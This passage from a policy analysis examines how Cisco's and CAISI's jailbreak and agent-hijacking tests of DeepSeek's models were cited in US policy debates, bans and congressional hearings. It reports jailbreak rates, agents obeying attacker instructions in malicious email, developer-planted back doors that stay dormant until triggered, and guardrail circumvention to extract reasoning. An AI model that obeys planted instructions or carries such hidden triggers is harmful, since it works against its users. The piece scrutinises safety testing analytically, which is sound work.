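OpenAI (2025) made a more political argument a week later. It linked to Cisco's post and wrote that DeepSeek's models were readier to explain how to do illegal and harmful things, giving identity fraud and the theft of intellectual property as examples. It said this willingness reflected the Communist Party's view that violating American intellectual property rights is "a feature, not a flaw".

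Cisco's post supports only part of that sentence. R1 did have the highest attack success rate, but OpenAI didn't mention there that its own GPT-4o had reached 86%. Cisco's post includes neither of OpenAI's two examples. Cisco's experiment couldn't show why R1's safeguards were weak, let alone connect them to the Party's attitude to American patents and copyrights. Cisco had guessed that DeepSeek's training methods were the cause.

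OpenAI proposed a new arrangement under the Commerce Department, perhaps created by "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute, to check foreign models for back doors and "malign influence". US companies that took part would get relief from state AI laws in return. OpenAI also suggested that security rules for data centres in friendly countries could ban certain Chinese equipment and models. It justified this by citing privacy and security risks such as the theft of intellectual property, and didn't mention jailbreaks there.

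The technology newsletter Platformer was sceptical about these submissions. Its *America crafts an AI action plan* argued that OpenAI and Meta had both invoked DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted long before anyone had heard of it. OpenAI, for example, used competition with China to argue that US law should let companies train models on copyrighted material. The timing is good evidence that R1 didn't create these demands, though it could still have given the companies a valid new reason for them.

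Claims about Anthropic's unpublished test had become stronger by the time they reached Congress. After a June 2025 hearing, Representative Haley Stevens sent a written question to Anthropic's Jack Clark (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). She recalled testimony that R1 answered questions about biological weapons "and other high-risk areas" with minimal refusal. She added that US models like Claude consistently refused the same requests, and described R1 as lacking safeguards.

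Anthropic's March submission covered only biological weapons and didn't compare R1 with Claude. Stevens attributed the broader account to Clark, so the additions may have come from Anthropic and not from Congress. Stevens asked what Congress should do to require or encourage safety tests of foreign models before they spread on US platforms, but didn't mention Anthropic's statement that R1 wasn't capable enough to be a direct national security concern.

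### Congress and the bans

A subcommittee of the House science committee had held Congress's first detailed hearing on DeepSeek in April. The long summary by Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter on technology hearings, describes members and witnesses discussing chips, research funding, user data and censorship, but not the jailbreak tests. *Testimony in Review*, by the R Street Institute, a think tank that employed one of the witnesses, focuses on the harvesting of user data.

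Gregory Allen of CSIS devoted his written testimony almost entirely to chips and export controls. He thought DeepSeek should be a wake-up call for the US, but that media coverage was out of proportion to its technical achievements. When a member asked how DeepSeek's app differed from its model, he said the app posed greater privacy and censorship risks.

Of the witnesses, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, came closest to the subject of security testing. Fist warned in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) that a developer could plant a back door in a model, which would behave normally until some condition was met, and that nobody has a good way to detect this. Fist thought Chinese models were probably not an acute threat in chatbots, but saw a clear risk in American organisations using them as agents. This problem differs from jailbreaking because the developer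 would be the attacker. None of the jailbreak or hijacking tests looked for back doors.

Fist also complained that the US government's first reaction to R1 had relied on DeepSeek's own account of what the model could do. Fist proposed a team of technical experts, possibly at NIST, to analyse foreign models before they became headline news. In an opening statement, Stevens (2025) asked how to test for AI risks and recalled an earlier bipartisan bill to authorise the AI Safety Institute. Interest in government testing of Chinese models therefore extended beyond the Trump administration.

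On 16 April the House Select Committee on the CCP released *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report's four main findings were that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, manipulated answers to suit Chinese propaganda, had very probably copied the abilities of US models through distillation, and appeared to use restricted Nvidia chips. None of these findings concerns jailbreaks.

The committee cited Cisco's jailbreak post in a footnote to the claim that DeepSeek sends user data to China, which the post doesn't discuss. The mistake doesn't undermine the claim, because the footnote also cites the relevant source, DeepSeek's privacy policy. But it shows how people could come to cite a jailbreak result as general evidence that DeepSeek is unsafe.

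The committee relied more directly on another security firm, Promptfoo, for its figure that DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics 85% of the time. Promptfoo also published failure rates for R1 on harmful requests, but the committee used only the censorship figure. It contrasted DeepSeek with American companies that "impose safeguards to limit genuinely harmful content", but cited Google's and OpenAI's own documentation rather than a test. The report also includes OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek's employees had got past the guardrails on OpenAI's models to extract their reasoning.

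According to the committee, privacy and censorship were also the main reasons for other countries' early restrictions on DeepSeek. It cited a news article about these restrictions dated 3 February 2025, the Monday after Cisco's Friday post, so the jailbreak results can't have influenced many of them. The committee wrote that efforts in Congress had also focused up to then on the app's data and security weaknesses.

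The committee went further than a ban on the app, recommending that Congress stop federal agencies from buying any AI model of Chinese origin or using one on government devices. It gave both national security and commercial competition as reasons, citing China's strategy of winning market share with cheap, open models.

Privacy is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app from an official's phone, but a weak reason to ban R1 from an agency's own servers, where the model sends nothing to China. Evidence that attackers can easily hijack an agent built on R1 would have been more relevant to the server ban, but CAISI didn't publish its test of this until five months later.

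The House Select Committee on the CCP continued to make other arguments. An opening statement at the June hearing called DeepSeek "a weapon for authoritarian control", citing censorship, propaganda and military use in support of a bill to track the location of advanced chips. In a later letter about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek, the committee cited a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which R1 wrote less secure code for certain users. The committee acknowledged that CrowdStrike couldn't establish the reason, but still treated the cause as known, concluding that R1 changed its output for people identified as enemies of the Party.

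Distillation also remained a concern. At a hearing in March 2026, a speaker accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of US models instead of paying for its own research, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's summary, *Industry Leaders Warn of Security Risks from PRC Technologies in U.S. Markets* (2026).

### CAISI's mandate and Lutnick's statement

In 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the plan of that name to 23 July and lists the evaluation of international models among its measures. According to NIST, the plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results. CAISI must also assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign AI, the state of international competition, and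 possible security weaknesses and malign foreign influence.

This is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for in March. Anthropic welcomed the plan in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. That doesn't show that the submission caused them, since Fist and others had proposed similar things and the Trump administration had its own reasons for wanting to measure Chinese AI.

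CAISI is also the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing. Anthropic, which made one of the four US models in the DeepSeek evaluation, had signed a testing agreement with the AI Safety Institute. Such agreements help CAISI do its job, but they also mean it was comparing a Chinese company's products with those of a company it works with.

CAISI released its evaluation ten weeks after the plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced it as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and drew conclusions that went well beyond its results.

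Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is fair for the jailbreak and hijacking tests, but it overstates the capability results, where NIST put the widest gap at "over 20%" more tasks solved.

The statement that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" has much less support. CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company, and none from other Chinese developers or from France, Canada or South Korea. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, resisted every public hijacking attack in its tests, so even a warning about "Chinese AI" would have been too broad.

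CAISI was more modest in the evaluation. According to MeriTalk, CAISI called the results preliminary and didn't claim that any model was better than another, either on a specific task or in general. This may be standard legal wording, since the evaluation was meant to compare models, but it's hard to reconcile with "dominates".

### Jailbreaks as one part of a larger case

NIST opened its summary with a single list, in which DeepSeek's models lagged behind US ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The findings under that heading measure very different things:

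| Finding | Result in NIST's summary | Who is directly affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks | R1-0528 responded to 94% of requests, US models to 8% | People a malicious user wants to harm |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 agents were 12 times as likely to obey an attacker | The agent's user |
| Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | People who read the answers |
| Cost | One US model was 35% cheaper on average | The customer |
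| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% | Nobody directly |

There is a reasonable argument for reporting adoption alongside security, because any weakness in a model matters more if more people use it. That argument doesn't apply to cost, since a high price doesn't make a model more dangerous and, if anything, should reduce the risk by discouraging people from using it.

NIST measured the rise of nearly 1,000% in adoption, almost an elevenfold increase, from January 2025, the month R1 came out. Fist testified in April that DeepSeek's models had been downloaded over 12 million times, compared with 24 million for Meta's. DeepSeek could therefore be growing very quickly and still be behind in total use, which is presumably why NIST described its adoption as both lagging and rising fast.

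The censorship result, like the twelvefold figure for hijacking, is a ratio without the underlying rates, so DeepSeek's models might have repeated inaccurate Party narratives in 4% of their answers or in 40%. According to Axios, the test used politically sensitive questions, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such an answer.

MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable US model, but NIST had found that the US model cost 35% less. That makes DeepSeek about 54% more expensive ($100 compared with $65 for the same work), so the error favoured DeepSeek. MeriTalk also gave DeepSeek's 94% jailbreak rate without the 8% for US models, so readers had no way to judge whether it was unusual.

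Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, told Axios he hoped the evaluation as a whole would win more bipartisan support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and for future bans on AI programs that foreign adversaries could misuse. Axios expected it to strengthen the position of members who already wanted a ban. Divyansh Kaushik of the consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies also combined several concerns, describing Chinese models as easy to subvert, prone to pushing Party narratives and fast-spreading, "like Huawei on steroids".

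The 94% jailbreak rate is probably the least relevant of the security findings to LaHood's bill. A jailbreak requires a user who wants a harmful answer, and few government employees are likely to seek help with a cyberattack on a work computer. Criminals could still download the weights after a ban. The hijacking result is better evidence for the bill, because a civil servant's agent could follow instructions in a malicious email through no fault of the civil servant. The strongest argument for keeping the app off official devices is still about data, which CAISI's jailbreak and hijacking findings don't address.

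### Objections and official responses

Eric Hartford's essay is the most detailed attack on the evaluation's purpose. He argued that the government had commissioned the evaluation to protect US companies from a cheap, open competitor, and called it "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". Lutnick's statement is good evidence that it was industrial policy. In it, he in effect praised the Commerce Department for "ensuring continued U.S. leadership" and told readers not to rely on foreign products, which a purely technical body would have had no reason to do.

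However, an evaluation can serve industrial policy and still be accurate. Hartford accepted the jailbreak finding and attributed it to DeepSeek spending less on safety. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the result means and why the government wanted to publish it.

Hartford also has some grounds for charging that NIST blurred the distinction between DeepSeek's app and copies of the weights that run elsewhere. In its summary, NIST counts downloads of the weights as part of a growing problem, then warns of risks to consumers and national security without separating the app from the weights. A reader who had heard about DeepSeek sending data to China could easily assume that the downloaded copies did the same.

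But the risks named in NIST's summary are weak security and censorship, and a person who downloads the weights gets both. The summary contains no claim that the weights spy on users. Hartford spent much of the essay refuting the idea that the model secretly transmits data, which is closer to what the Select Committee had argued about the app in April. The essay is more convincing as a reply to how people talked about CAISI's evaluation than to NIST's summary.

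Hartford also objected that CAISI had tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. The censorship result therefore can't establish that US models are politically neutral, even if DeepSeek's models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's inaccurate claims more often. CAISI had instructions to look for foreign influence, which explains why it didn't test for American bias.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the April hearing that a "Cold War" over AI would benefit nobody, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. In December, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) advised policymakers to base decisions on a detailed understanding of how people deploy Chinese open-weight models. That advice supports a narrower version of Hartford's complaint, because a rule designed for the app may make little sense for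 a company running R1 behind its own filter.

DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment on Cisco's test, and neither the company nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly disputed Cisco's or CAISI's jailbreak figures. The closest DeepSeek came to a reply was the safety report it published with its *Nature* paper, thirteen days before CAISI's evaluation. In it, DeepSeek acknowledged that jailbreaks worked on R1's weights and argued that its filter made the hosted service much safer.

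### Did politics affect the measurements?

Politics determined the subject of CAISI's evaluation. The Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and R1 had made DeepSeek the best-known Chinese developer. The plan also called for an assessment of US and "adversary" systems, which explains why CAISI compared US models with Chinese ones and left out models from other countries. It doesn't explain why all four US models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI may have chosen them because they were among the strongest available, or because it already had close contacts with the companies.

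The language was political too. The phrase "adversary AI", which Lutnick used in a press statement, describes the developer's home country rather than anything CAISI measured. NIST also used the word "adversary" in describing CAISI's duties.

There is much less evidence that politics changed the measurements themselves. Hartford's case that it did rests on the government's motive and on CAISI's use of private benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. Both are reasons for caution, but neither shows that anyone altered a score or rigged a test. DeepSeek itself reported an 85.9% unsafe rate for the unfiltered R1, so it is hard to argue that CAISI needed to exaggerate.

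CAISI's later work is a further check on political influence, because a politically controlled agency would be expected to avoid publishing results that help a Chinese competitor. On 1 May 2026, under the same administration, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than the US comparison model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more to use than GPT-5.4 mini. In 2025, a US model had been 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

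The method doesn't look designed to favour or hurt DeepSeek. CAISI excluded US models that performed much worse than V4 or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It compared costs only on tasks that both models had solved. It left two benchmarks out of the cost comparison for stated technical reasons, and a different choice could have changed the five-to-two score. CAISI also committed in advance to its overall set of benchmarks, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

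In its report on V4, CAISI judged the model to be further behind the US frontier than DeepSeek's own benchmarks had suggested, but also called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

A favourable cost result in 2026 can't prove that the 2025 jailbreak test was fair. DeepSeek also publishes its prices, which makes costs easier for outsiders to check and would have given CAISI less room to skew them. Still, CAISI passed up an obvious chance to embarrass DeepSeek. Its V4 report contains no jailbreak results, although FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found V4-Pro still easy to jailbreak that same spring.
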